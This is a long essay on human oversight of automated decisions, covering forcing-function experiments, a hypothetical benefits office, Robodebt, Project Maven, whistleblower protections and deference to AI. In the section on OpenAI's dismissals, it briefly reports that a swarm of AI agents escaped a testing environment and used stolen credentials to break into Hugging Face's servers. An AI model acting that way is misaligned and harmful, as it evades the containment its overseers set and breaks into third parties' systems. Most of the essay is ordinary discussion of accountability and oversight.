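For *Abstracted Away* (2026), Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, three graduate students in the United States, recorded 16 hours of discussion about feeling out of place in AI research. One of their examples is a data science assignment on predicting insurance risk from medical records. It required students to remove people whose data lay far from the norm, a group that would have included all three of them. A discussion question raised the possibility that the model would then serve such people worse, but the automatic grader did not allow students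 to address the problem.

Raman and colleagues link their alienation to abstraction (leaving out detail) that loses touch with the situation it is meant to describe. Such abstraction can lead researchers to discount what some people say, separate a method from its purpose, lose sight of who is affected, or ignore their own unease. They recommend treating that unease as a signal and discussing it with others. They offer this as a way to interpret experience and don't claim that it holds for everyone. Unease is a good reason to look more closely, but it can't settle whether removing the unusual patients was a mistake. To find out, the students would have needed to train the model with and without those patients and compare its errors on people like them.

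### Criticism from a stated position

Louise Amoore objected that nobody can stand outside an algorithm to judge it. Haraway (1988) had already argued in *Situated Knowledges* that judgement doesn't require an outside view. She calls the claim to see everything from nowhere a "god trick", and considers the claim that every view is equally good to be the same trick in another form. All knowledge is situated, meaning it comes from someone in a particular place, with particular instruments and interests. People become more objective by saying where they stand, so that others can question them and add what they missed. Haraway thinks people with little power often notice things that the powerful overlook, but she warns against romanticising them, because their views need examination too. A caseworker could apply this by writing in a file, "I have seen the bank records and spoken to the claimant,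 but not to her brother," so that the next person knows what is left to check.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman applied Haraway's idea to design, drawing on twenty years inside a multinational corporation. *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production* (Suchman, 2000) describes two habits that let designers avoid responsibility. In "design from nowhere", they deliver solutions to users they have never met. In "detached intimacy", they become so absorbed in their own professional world that nobody outside it can challenge them. Suchman instead proposes "located accountability", in which designers work out their place in the chain of people who make, sell, adapt and use a system, and answer for their part in it. No one in the chain controls the result, but Suchman does not accept that as an excuse. Likewise, a reviewer who didn't build the model or set the targets can still answer for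 what she checked and what she let through.

### Judging before the machine answers

A caseworker can read the deposits, write "continue" or "suspend" with a reason, and only then look at the model's score. She will then know whether she disagrees with the model. If she sees the score first, she may never form a different view.

Designers can build features into software that make people think before they proceed. These are called "cognitive forcing functions", and the idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists do a similar job. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test of them with AI advice, and it predates the wide use of chatbots. Participants looked at photographs of meals and were asked to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. A simulated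 AI offered suggestions, and was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the scored questions.

Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The three designs did about equally well. The table shows the results for finding the right ingredient.

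| | Correct, all questions | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing design | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forced reflection more than tripled the share of questions that people answered correctly when the AI was wrong. But they still followed almost half of its wrong suggestions, and did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

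Overall accuracy rose by only one point, although a gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions should have raised it by almost five. This is probably because people who had to think also rejected more good suggestions. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether accepting a bad suggestion does more harm than rejecting a good one.

This experiment gives only mixed evidence that users dislike the interfaces that help them, though people often cite it as proof. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also liked them slightly less on average (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5), but this difference could be due to chance. The clearer pattern was that people handled the AI's mistakes best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. An office that chose its software based on staff preference could therefore pick the version that let the most errors through.

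The benefit also differed between people. Buçinca and colleagues split participants in half by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Both halves got better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. On the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, only those who enjoy such thinking more improved significantly, from 2% to 11%. They also liked the forcing designs less than the other half did.

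Newer systems often present a plan and a long draft instead of a single suggestion, which gives people much more to check. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested 214 people on writing tasks such as analysing a set of product reviews. Before judging the AI's draft, one group had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, another had to consider how the result would change if one step were different, and a third had to do both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work more demanding. Doing both did not help further and may have been worse. Users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, which is another reason not to rely on their ratings.

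The type of question matters, and asking more questions is not always better. For a benefits office, a useful question might be "What would have to be true for these deposits to be wages?" This example is an extrapolation, because judging a draft is quite different from deciding whether to stop someone's income.

The Swedish mammography trial offers some support from clinical practice, because its radiologists looked at each image before they switched on the AI's marks. But the trial did not test the effect of this delay separately.

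People who judge a case before seeing the model's answer can still be influenced by its earlier answers, and no interface removes this limit. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, even people's first answers drifted towards the network's bias. A caseworker who has worked with a model for a year may write down the answer it would give and believe it is her own judgement.

### Evidence from outside the system

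To correct for that drift, she needs information that the model did not select. She might phone the claimant, ask for a letter or open an older part of the file. Petrov had his radar operators, and the social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial had the caller's report. Neither case proves that the extra source changed the outcome, but without such a source a reviewer can do little more than repeat the model's reasoning.

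The main drawback of checking a second source is the time it takes, perhaps fifteen minutes for a call and a document. The check can also falsely confirm an error. If an employer reports a worker's wages under the wrong name, the mistake may appear in both the tax record and the benefits file, and a caseworker who compares the two will be wrongly reassured. She should ask where each record came from before she counts it as a second source.

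Talking to the people affected can also show that the question itself is wrong. Suchman describes a large law firm where her team was designing technology. The lawyers described coding documents for a database as mindless work, suitable for automation or outsourcing. The coders worked on a lower floor that the lawyers seldom visited. When her team went there, they found a lively group whose work took a good deal of interpretation and judgement. The team then designed a system that automated the tedious parts and left the judgement to the coders.

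The conversations also put the team in an awkward position. The firm's director of technology told them that senior managers were considering sending the work to the Philippines, and asked them not to tell the coders' supervisor. The team kept the secret, but they checked their report with the supervisor and used it to explain what the firm would lose by moving the work. The coders were still there when the project ended, partly because they had made their own work cheaper.

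The coders had an interest in calling their work skilled, just as a claimant has an interest in calling a deposit a loan. Suchman's team had watched the work as well as asking about it. A caseworker can similarly check a claimant's account by requesting the messages in which the loan was agreed. A call may also frighten the claimant, who has to explain her family's finances to an official.

### How can a reviewer tell whether she is right?

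All these habits could leave a reviewer more confident but no more accurate, so she needs a way to check her accuracy. The simplest is to record each disagreement with the machine, her reason, and what later evidence showed. If she was right in 70 of 100 disagreements about loans but only 30 of 100 about self-employment, she should trust her judgement on loans and get help with self-employment. Agre's experience suggests that writing down one case also makes similar ones easier to notice.

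A record of the cases where a reviewer disagreed with the model leaves out the mistakes they share, so somebody also has to check a random sample of the cases where they agreed. The record can also harm the reviewer if managers treat every entry as a delay, so the office should agree beforehand how to use it.

The office can test a reviewer more directly by taking old cases in which the right answer is certain, adding a wrong recommendation to each and mixing them into her work. It then learns what share of these errors she catches, which it can't learn from her ordinary decisions. Airport security software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. Regular planted errors might also keep her alert, but too many could make her suspicious of correct recommendations, like the radiologists who raised more false alarms when cancers were common.

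A few tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%, but 100 tests would take ten weeks at two per working day. The planted errors must also resemble the model's real ones, because a reviewer can score well on obvious mistakes and miss subtle ones. Staff may resent the tests as traps, especially if poor results lead to discipline rather than more time or a better screen.

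She can also decide some cases without a score. This shows how she decides by herself and gives her practice, which may slow the loss of skill. Occasional practice may not be enough, since the Polish doctors still worked without AI on some days and their unaided detection rate fell anyway. Working without the machine is also unfair to some claimants if the machine is good. In the meals experiment, people without AI were right 42% of the time, compared with 56% for people with it. An office should therefore keep such cases few and have a second person check any decision to stop a payment.

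### One day with 34 claims

Suppose the caseworker in the second benefits office has 400 minutes a day for casework. In the first office, at four minutes per flagged claim, she would get through 100 claims. Using all of these measures, she gets through 34.

| What she does | Cases | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the claim, then opens the score | 30 | 6 | 180 |
| Makes enquiries where she is unsure or disagrees with the score | 8 of the 30 | 15 | 120 |
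| Investigates cases where she and the model agree, chosen at random | 2 of the 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Decides with the full file and no score | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| Updates her record and reads the results of earlier cases | – | – | 22 |

In one of the morning's cases, a man receives £6 from each of nine people every Thursday. She writes "continue: too small and too many people for wages". The score is 91 out of 100. She phones him, and he explains that he books a football pitch and his friends pay him back. He sends the booking, and his payments continue.

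After lunch the software selects a case in which she and the model both recommended suspending the payment. The deposits looked like a salary, but the claimant's former partner explains that they are child maintenance, which the office's rules don't count as income. She would have stopped the payment without hesitating. She adds a note to check the file for children before she reads the deposits.

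Two of the 30 claims were planted errors, and she caught one. The other involved a student grant paid in three instalments. Judging first didn't help there, because she had wrongly written "suspend" before she saw the score.

Leaving out the two tests, she has decided 32 claims. Suppose that a quarter of the model's flags are wrong, and that she catches one mistake in five at the first office's pace and three in four at this one. The first office's 100 claims include 25 from honest people, 20 of whom lose their money. Her 32 claims include eight from honest people, two of whom lose their money. But much of that difference exists because 68 claims are still waiting. While they wait, honest claimants keep their income and the office keeps paying people who are hiding earnings.

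To review all 100 this way, the office would need about three caseworkers, who would wrongly suspend about six people instead of 20. For two more salaries, 14 fewer families a day would lose their income by mistake. The catch rates here are invented, but an office could replace them with its own results from planted errors and random checks. If it can't afford three caseworkers, it could have the model flag fewer people.

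### Can habits fix a structural problem?

In the first office, a caseworker who tried this would meet a third of her target and might well lose her job. Critics say such advice asks individuals to make up for their managers' decisions, and they are right about the first office. With four minutes per claim, the caseworker can do little more than form a quick opinion before looking at the score and keep a tally of doubtful cases. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal could likewise add to the work of people who already have the least power.

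Malik and Malik answer that structural change needs people who want it, and that something has to produce those people. That is reasonable, but a change in attitude does not by itself change a target. Habits are more useful to an institution when they produce evidence. One caseworker may see three loan repayments wrongly flagged in a month and put it down to chance. If ten caseworkers each have three such cases and compare their tallies, they have thirty, and a manager, union or auditor can ask why the model keeps making that mistake.

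Acting together also spreads the risk. Raman and colleagues suggest joint statements and reading groups for junior researchers, who are easy to punish individually, and expect senior people to use their position to protect them. A team leader in the benefits office could do more for independent judgement by lengthening the four-minute target than any caseworker could by trying harder. Caseworkers could use the extra time to practise the habits.

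### Does criticism from inside make a system more acceptable?

Some critics object to the habits even when they work. A careful reviewer removes the most embarrassing mistakes and gives the office a good defence against its opponents, so she may keep in place a system that should have been abolished. Harney and Moten made a similar complaint about critical academics.

Agre's career partly supports this. Researchers cited the Pengi paper widely, and Agre believed one reason was that its ideas happened to suit a military shift towards autonomous battlefield robots. He had meant to challenge his field's basic assumptions. The military and AI researchers soon agreed on the need for "autonomous agents", with little involvement from him or Chapman. He wondered whether his laboratory had tolerated their odd research because it matched military thinking, and concluded that he could not know.

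Companies can also adopt the language of criticism on purpose. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) reports that, of 36 prominent statements of AI principles in one survey, two were from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Green argues that much of this "tech ethics" is vague, has no means of enforcement and concentrates on individual engineers, so companies can call themselves ethical without changing what they do. This is called "ethics-washing", and a company could use a conscientious reviewer for the same purpose.

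As with the oversight policies that Green criticised, much depends on whether the office would run the model without her, which she will rarely know for certain. If it would, the man who books the football pitch keeps his income because she phoned him, and making the office look better seems a minor drawback.

She can look at what the office does with her findings. If it publishes its error rates and pauses any type of flag that her record shows is usually wrong, it makes better decisions and also gives its opponents better arguments. Her record still can't show whether the office should be searching claimants' bank accounts at all, so she would have to raise that separately. If the office advertises her presence but never acts on what she reports, her work mostly protects the office, and she has reason to consider refusing the work or leaving.

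## When should a person inside object, refuse or leave?

A person who thinks a system is doing harm should usually object first, preferably with colleagues, because an objection can change the system for everyone and is less risky than refusing or leaving. Refusing makes sense when she would otherwise have to vouch for a check she can't carry out. Leaving makes sense when her employer no longer responds to objections and she would do more to defend the system than to improve it by staying. How much she can risk depends a good deal on her legal protection and on whether anyone will act with her.

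### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the usual way of thinking about this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who see an organisation getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining or protesting, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice time to work. Refusal is partly exit and partly voice. A caseworker who stays in her job but won't confirm a suspension on the risk score alone withdraws some of her labour and can still argue for a change.

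Objections can be more effective when the people making them might leave. Suppose six of the twenty caseworkers in the first benefits office object to the target of four minutes per claim. The manager can keep the target if he thinks they will stay whatever he does, but if he believes all six will leave, he may allow more time per claim rather than lose 30% of his caseworkers at once. The threat of leaving works better for people with scarce skills than for people the office could replace in a week.

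Actual departures can have the opposite effect, because the people who care most about quality often leave first. In Hirschman's example, the parents who would have fought hardest to improve a declining state school move their children to a private one. If the six caseworkers resign one by one over a year, the manager can replace each of them and end the year with a full staff and no complaints.

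### Google employees and Project Maven

In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's work on Project Maven, for which it supplied software that picked out objects in drone footage. They also asked him to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Google replied that the software was for non-offensive uses and only flagged images for people to review. About 4,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned.

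In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms, but allowed other military work. The employees had won the end of one contract and part of the policy they wanted, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers.

The policy lasted less than seven years before Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements on using AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google's contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It forbids domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons only where there is no appropriate human oversight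 and control, according to a BBC report cited in 王's *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (2026).

Some employees objected again before they left. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how he pressed senior colleagues, including chief scientist Jeff Dean, to keep Google from signing. Managers assured staff that the company would not give in, but nobody evaluated the framework he had proposed, and Google quietly signed. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October and spoke to the BBC despite restrictions in her contract. She said colleagues feared retaliation. Google told the BBC it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

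It is hard to know why employees' objections worked in 2018 and failed in 2026. Google's share of Maven was small, so it lost little by giving it up. By 2026, Google's competitors were signing similar agreements, and the Pentagon had already punished Anthropic for refusing its terms. Google had also fired about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. But even in 2018, the employees won only a policy that the company could rewrite without asking them.

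### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired both of them and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

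OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details publicly. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face break-in.

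The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which it was his job to do. Wang said the company's reason was her access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models "monitorable", meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice misbehaviour. He said he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

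The two sides disagree about the company's motive as well as its rules. ABC News reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. All three alleged that the company's stated reasons were pretexts, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They also say they followed the company's working norms at the time. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while they were working on it. An outsider would need the written rules, the findings of OpenAI's investigation, and some idea of how the company treated other employees who did the same things to settle the matter. OpenAI is entitled to keep secrets, and an evaluator's access depends on people handling them carefully. But even a justified dismissal can frighten careful employees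 if nobody tells them what the limits were. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would make sense whichever account is true.

They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors less access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations whose staff would evaluate its safety work from inside the company. The worry about access was better founded. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, under the November terms, evaluators from Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance.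 None of the four organisations can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

The terms also affect what an employee can achieve by speaking up. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that when a researcher tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. A worried employee can therefore achieve more than before, though much less than if she could speak to the public directly.

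### A warning about Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, an example from outside the technology industry, closely resembles the hypothetical benefits office. From 2016, the government used a simple automated calculation to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The calculation took a person's yearly earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those for which she had truthfully reported no income. The government could then tell her she owed it money, and she had to find old payslips to show she didn't.

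Compliance officers had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records. In early 2017 one of them, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of her department to warn that the new process was raising debts people did not owe. The department kept relying on averaged income until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020 the government announced refunds of A$721 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal".

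Taylor was right, and she had taken her objection to the person best placed to act on it. But she couldn't pause a single debt, and the government was counting on the scheme for large savings. The court case forced the government to show that the law allowed the calculation, which her email could not do. Her warning still mattered as evidence that senior officials had heard about the problem more than two years before they stopped using the calculation.

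### What protects a person who objects?

No single law protects everyone who questions an automated system. The main protections cover different people, and each has gaps that affect the people in these cases.

| Protection | Whom it covers | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Professional codes | Members of registered professions, such as nurses and doctors | A code can require someone to speak up but can't give her job back |
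| Collective agreements | Workers for whom a union bargains | They bind the employer only on what the union won, and only while they last |
| EU whistleblower directive | Staff, contractors, job applicants and former staff who report breaches of certain EU laws | Harmful practices that are legal, and military AI |
| California's SB 53 | Employees of the largest AI developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Contractors, most other staff and all smaller harms |

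The code for British nurses requires them to act without delay if they believe patients are at risk. A nurse who thinks a sepsis alert is wrong can therefore point to a duty that her manager can't waive. Most benefits caseworkers and AI researchers have no equivalent. The caseworker could use Britain's general whistleblowing law of 1998, which lets workers claim compensation if an employer punishes them for reporting, in the public interest, matters such as a breach of a legal duty. It might cover her if she reported that the office was unlawfully stopping payments, but probably not if she complained only that four minutes was too short.

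A union can challenge the system itself as well as defend members against dismissal. Houston's school district used a company's secret formula to score teachers on their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. Teachers and their union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge let part of the case go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district then agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify. A collective agreement can also give workers a right to refuse. The 2023 agreement between the Writers Guild of America and the Hollywood studios barred the studios from requiring writers to use AI software.

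American labour law also protects most private employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. The law excludes supervisors, and it gives much weaker protection to protests about what the company sells or to whom. A contract with the Pentagon, for example, is harder to describe as a working condition than a four-minute target, which clearly is one.

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. A person needs reasonable grounds to believe that what she reports is true. She can go to her employer's internal channel or directly to a public authority, but can go to the press only in certain cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. If her employer then punishes her, it has to prove that it had another reason. A caseworker in an EU benefits office can't yet report a breach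 of the AI Act's oversight duties, because those duties don't apply until December 2027. She could still report a breach of data protection law, which the directive also covers. The directive doesn't help Google's employees with military contracts, because the AI Act exempts military uses.

SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026 and is narrower. It protects safety staff who report that a developer has broken SB 53 or that there is a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report. The law covers reports made to California's attorney general, a federal authority,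 or someone inside the company with the power to act. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so even a safety researcher covered by SB 53 would take a risk by telling METR something her employer wanted to keep confidential.

These laws mostly help employees after they have been harmed, and a lawsuit can take years. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is suing in a California state court. He says he lost his job after repeatedly raising concerns about the chatbot Grok. A caseworker with a month's savings may not be able to wait for a judge, so a union that can negotiate this week may help her more than a stronger right in court.

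### Should someone who fears AI work at an AI company?

Most people in these cases joined an organisation and later came to object to something it did. Some AI researchers face the question earlier, because they already think the company's main product could be catastrophic before they apply.

Korbak and colleagues argue for working inside AI companies because safety staff see risks before anyone else does, and they call researchers inside OpenAI "a frontline defense". Insiders' views can also carry more weight with these companies than outsiders' views, because the companies depend on their staff. In 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter arguing that the world needs to be able to control how fast AI advances. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts that level of support as a reason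 for hope.

An endorsement is easy for a company to give, though. The letter will count as successful voice if a company delays or limits a model because of it. OpenAI's record on its own safety teams is also discouraging. It dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both leaders left, another safety team that October when its leader resigned, and a third in February 2026, according to The Next Web. This could be Hirschman's problem, in which voice is lost when the critics leave. But Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI* that Jan Leike, one of the Superalignment leaders, said the company had given the team too few resources, which would mean that voice had failed before he left.

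The first argument against working inside is that it can make a person complicit in wrongdoing. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) shows that Liguori left over existing military contracts, not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. Someone who believes that her work helps to do wrong has a reason to stop even if the company carries on without her. The best answer to her is that the company will hire a replacement who cares less, so she would avoid complicity but leave other people somewhat less safe. This answer is weaker if few people can do her job, because her departure then slows the company down. It could also be used to excuse almost any harmful work, since almost anyone could claim that their replacement would be worse.

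Money makes it harder to judge one's own case. Staff at AI companies often hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat and let him keep the shares. Critics outside the companies also have to please the people who fund them, and a few years of high pay can make an employee free to leave, but only if she sets the money aside and decides how much is enough.

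Critics also argue that respected safety researchers make a dangerous company look responsible, much as a careful reviewer can make a bad benefits system easier to defend. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in which companies set up idealistic teams, lose interest in them, and break them up after staff speak out. A researcher may answer that she can publicly withdraw the credibility she lends. She can do so as long as she is free to speak, which is why more than a dozen current and former AI employees asked for stronger whistleblower protection, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported.

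People who leave can still object. In 2025, former OpenAI employees joined outside experts in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Weeks later, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that its non-profit would keep control, though it still restructured its business that autumn. Others had also opposed the plan, so the former employees were not solely responsible for the change. But they had written to officials with power over the company, which few of them could have done safely while they worked there. People who leave a company can also stay in the field, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic. On Hirschman's account, his move puts pressure on OpenAI only if Anthropic really is more careful.

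The hardest problem for someone inside is that her judgement may change without her noticing. Her employer chooses her goals and much of her evidence, and her colleagues mostly share its view of the risks, so she could become "of the loop" while still thinking of herself as its critic. Hirschman described a related trap. If a person stays to prevent something worse, every decline in the organisation seems to give her another reason to stay, and she may never leave. One precaution is to decide in advance, as a reviewer does when she judges a case before seeing the score. Before she starts, a researcher could write down what would make her resign, such as the company deploying a model whose reasoning it can't monitor, and give the list to a friend who works elsewhere.

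Most of the evidence on both sides is testimony from people who have already chosen. Records of internal objections, made before anyone knew the outcome, would be better evidence if they showed how often a company changed a decision and how often it overruled its staff. Researchers could also interview the same employees before they leave and a year afterwards. If most came to think they had excused too much, that would support the worry about judgement, although people also tend to justify decisions they have already made. To test the argument about replacements, researchers could compare what safety teams achieved before and after their leaders left with what similar teams achieved under leaders who stayed. AI companies hold nearly all of these records, and a researcher with a job offer from one could ask to see some before accepting.

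## Would another arrangement protect people better than a reviewer in the loop?

Another arrangement would protect people better for many decisions. An organisation can fully automate the decision, prove that its human oversight works before using a system, give the people affected a strong right to challenge decisions, or let the public set the system's goals. It can also combine these arrangements, with or without a reviewer.

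| Arrangement | Who holds power | Main cost | Typical failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring to the machine | Whoever builds the model and sets its threshold | Audits, but little per case | The same mistake hits the same kind of person again and again | Many experiments on average accuracy, fewer on who bears the errors |
| Institutional oversight | The agency, and whoever must approve its plans | Months of testing before launch | The system does well in the test and worse afterwards | Good evidence of the problem, little on the remedy |
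| Contestation | The person affected, once she appeals | Her time, and staff to hear appeals | Most people never appeal | Court cases that stopped bad schemes |
| Collective steering | The public, if officials act on its answer | Recruiting and informing hundreds of people | Officials ignore the result, or a majority overlooks a minority | A few documented processes, including one in Taiwan |

### Tying yourself to the mast

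Most critics of human review want to improve it, but Himmelreich (2026), a philosopher at Syracuse University, argues in the talk *Humans Out of the Loop* that people should leave the loop altogether in some situations.

An overseer must recognise hard cases to know when to trust the machine over her own judgement. Himmelreich argues that people mistake hard cases for easy ones. For example, a radiologist might dismiss the AI's warning about a shadow that looks obviously harmless, although shadows of that kind often fool radiologists. People are therefore least likely to follow the AI's advice in the cases where it would help most. Himmelreich proposes that decision-makers who know their weakness should commit in advance to following the AI, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. If they don't, he argues, third parties may make that commitment for them.

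Many experiments on automation bias found the opposite problem, that people follow bad advice too readily. The same reviewer can reject some good advice and follow some bad advice. Committing to defer to the machine would stop her from rejecting good advice, but she would then follow all the bad advice too. She would make fewer mistakes overall only if fewer than half of her overrides were right.

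Another arrangement often protects people better when the machine is much better than the person at the task. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in a psychology magazine, cites a study in which experienced radiologists diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans with about 60% accuracy and an AI system with 80%. The article suggests that people override such systems partly because they want to contribute something and feel it is wrong merely to confirm an answer. It argues against removing people, because the results could then never be better than the machine's own. Instead, it proposes letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about and passing the rest to a person.

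The AI also has to be better in the cases the commitment covers, which a good average doesn't guarantee. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 test questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 of them, or 38%, so anyone who had promised to follow it would have been wrong on the other 76. But giving these questions to people didn't easily solve the problem. With one form of AI assistance, people adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time. The study limits Himmelreich's argument but doesn't refute it, because he is concerned with cases that people find hard without noticing, whereas the study examined questions that were hard for the AI.

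A good average can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Suppose a benefits office must decide 10,000 claims, and 1,000 of them are from self-employed people whose income varies from month to month.

| | Machine's errors | Caseworkers' errors |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 other claims | 200 (2.2%) | 900 (10%) |
| 1,000 self-employed claims | 300 (30%) | 100 (10%) |
| All claims | 500 (5%) | 1,000 (10%) |

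The machine makes half as many errors overall as caseworkers do, but it is three times as likely as a caseworker to make an error on a self-employed person's claim. If the office deferred to the machine only for the other 9,000 claims, instead of all of them, the total would fall to 300 errors. The office would have to measure errors separately for each group to discover this, and it might not think of checking self-employed people until they complained.

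Adding a reviewer doesn't reliably solve this problem either. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used an AI system to look for possible fraud. Human oversight was part of the process, but the outcomes were still discriminatory, and the authorities wrongly asked more than 20,000 parents to repay significant sums.

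A person may also have information that the machine lacks. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a "total evidence" account, in which a person weighs the AI's advice together with everything else she knows. This keeps her thinking about the case, which should slow the loss of expertise, and it gives her a reason to distrust the advice when, for example, she knows that someone entered the wrong date of birth. Himmelreich could reply that people are bad at this weighing. One compromise would let a caseworker depart from the machine's answer only if she records a fact that it did not have, such as something she learned in a phone call. A hunch would not be enough. An office could test this rule by checking how often the departures are right.

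A commitment to defer to an AI system should have an end, just as Odysseus's crew untied him once they had passed the Sirens. For example, people could take the decisions back on a set date, or if the error rate in any group exceeds a set limit. It also matters who makes the commitment, because a doctor who binds herself may be trying to protect her patients, while a manager who binds her may mainly want to avoid paying her salary. If she is no longer allowed to disagree, the organisation should put its own name on the decision, because using hers would only shift the blame to her.

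### Proving that oversight works first

Ben Green, who criticised policies that rely on human oversight, proposes to move the burden of proof from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision and show evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public could then review these justifications, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. The agency could no longer answer criticism by promising a reviewer if the evidence showed that reviewers can't catch the system's mistakes.

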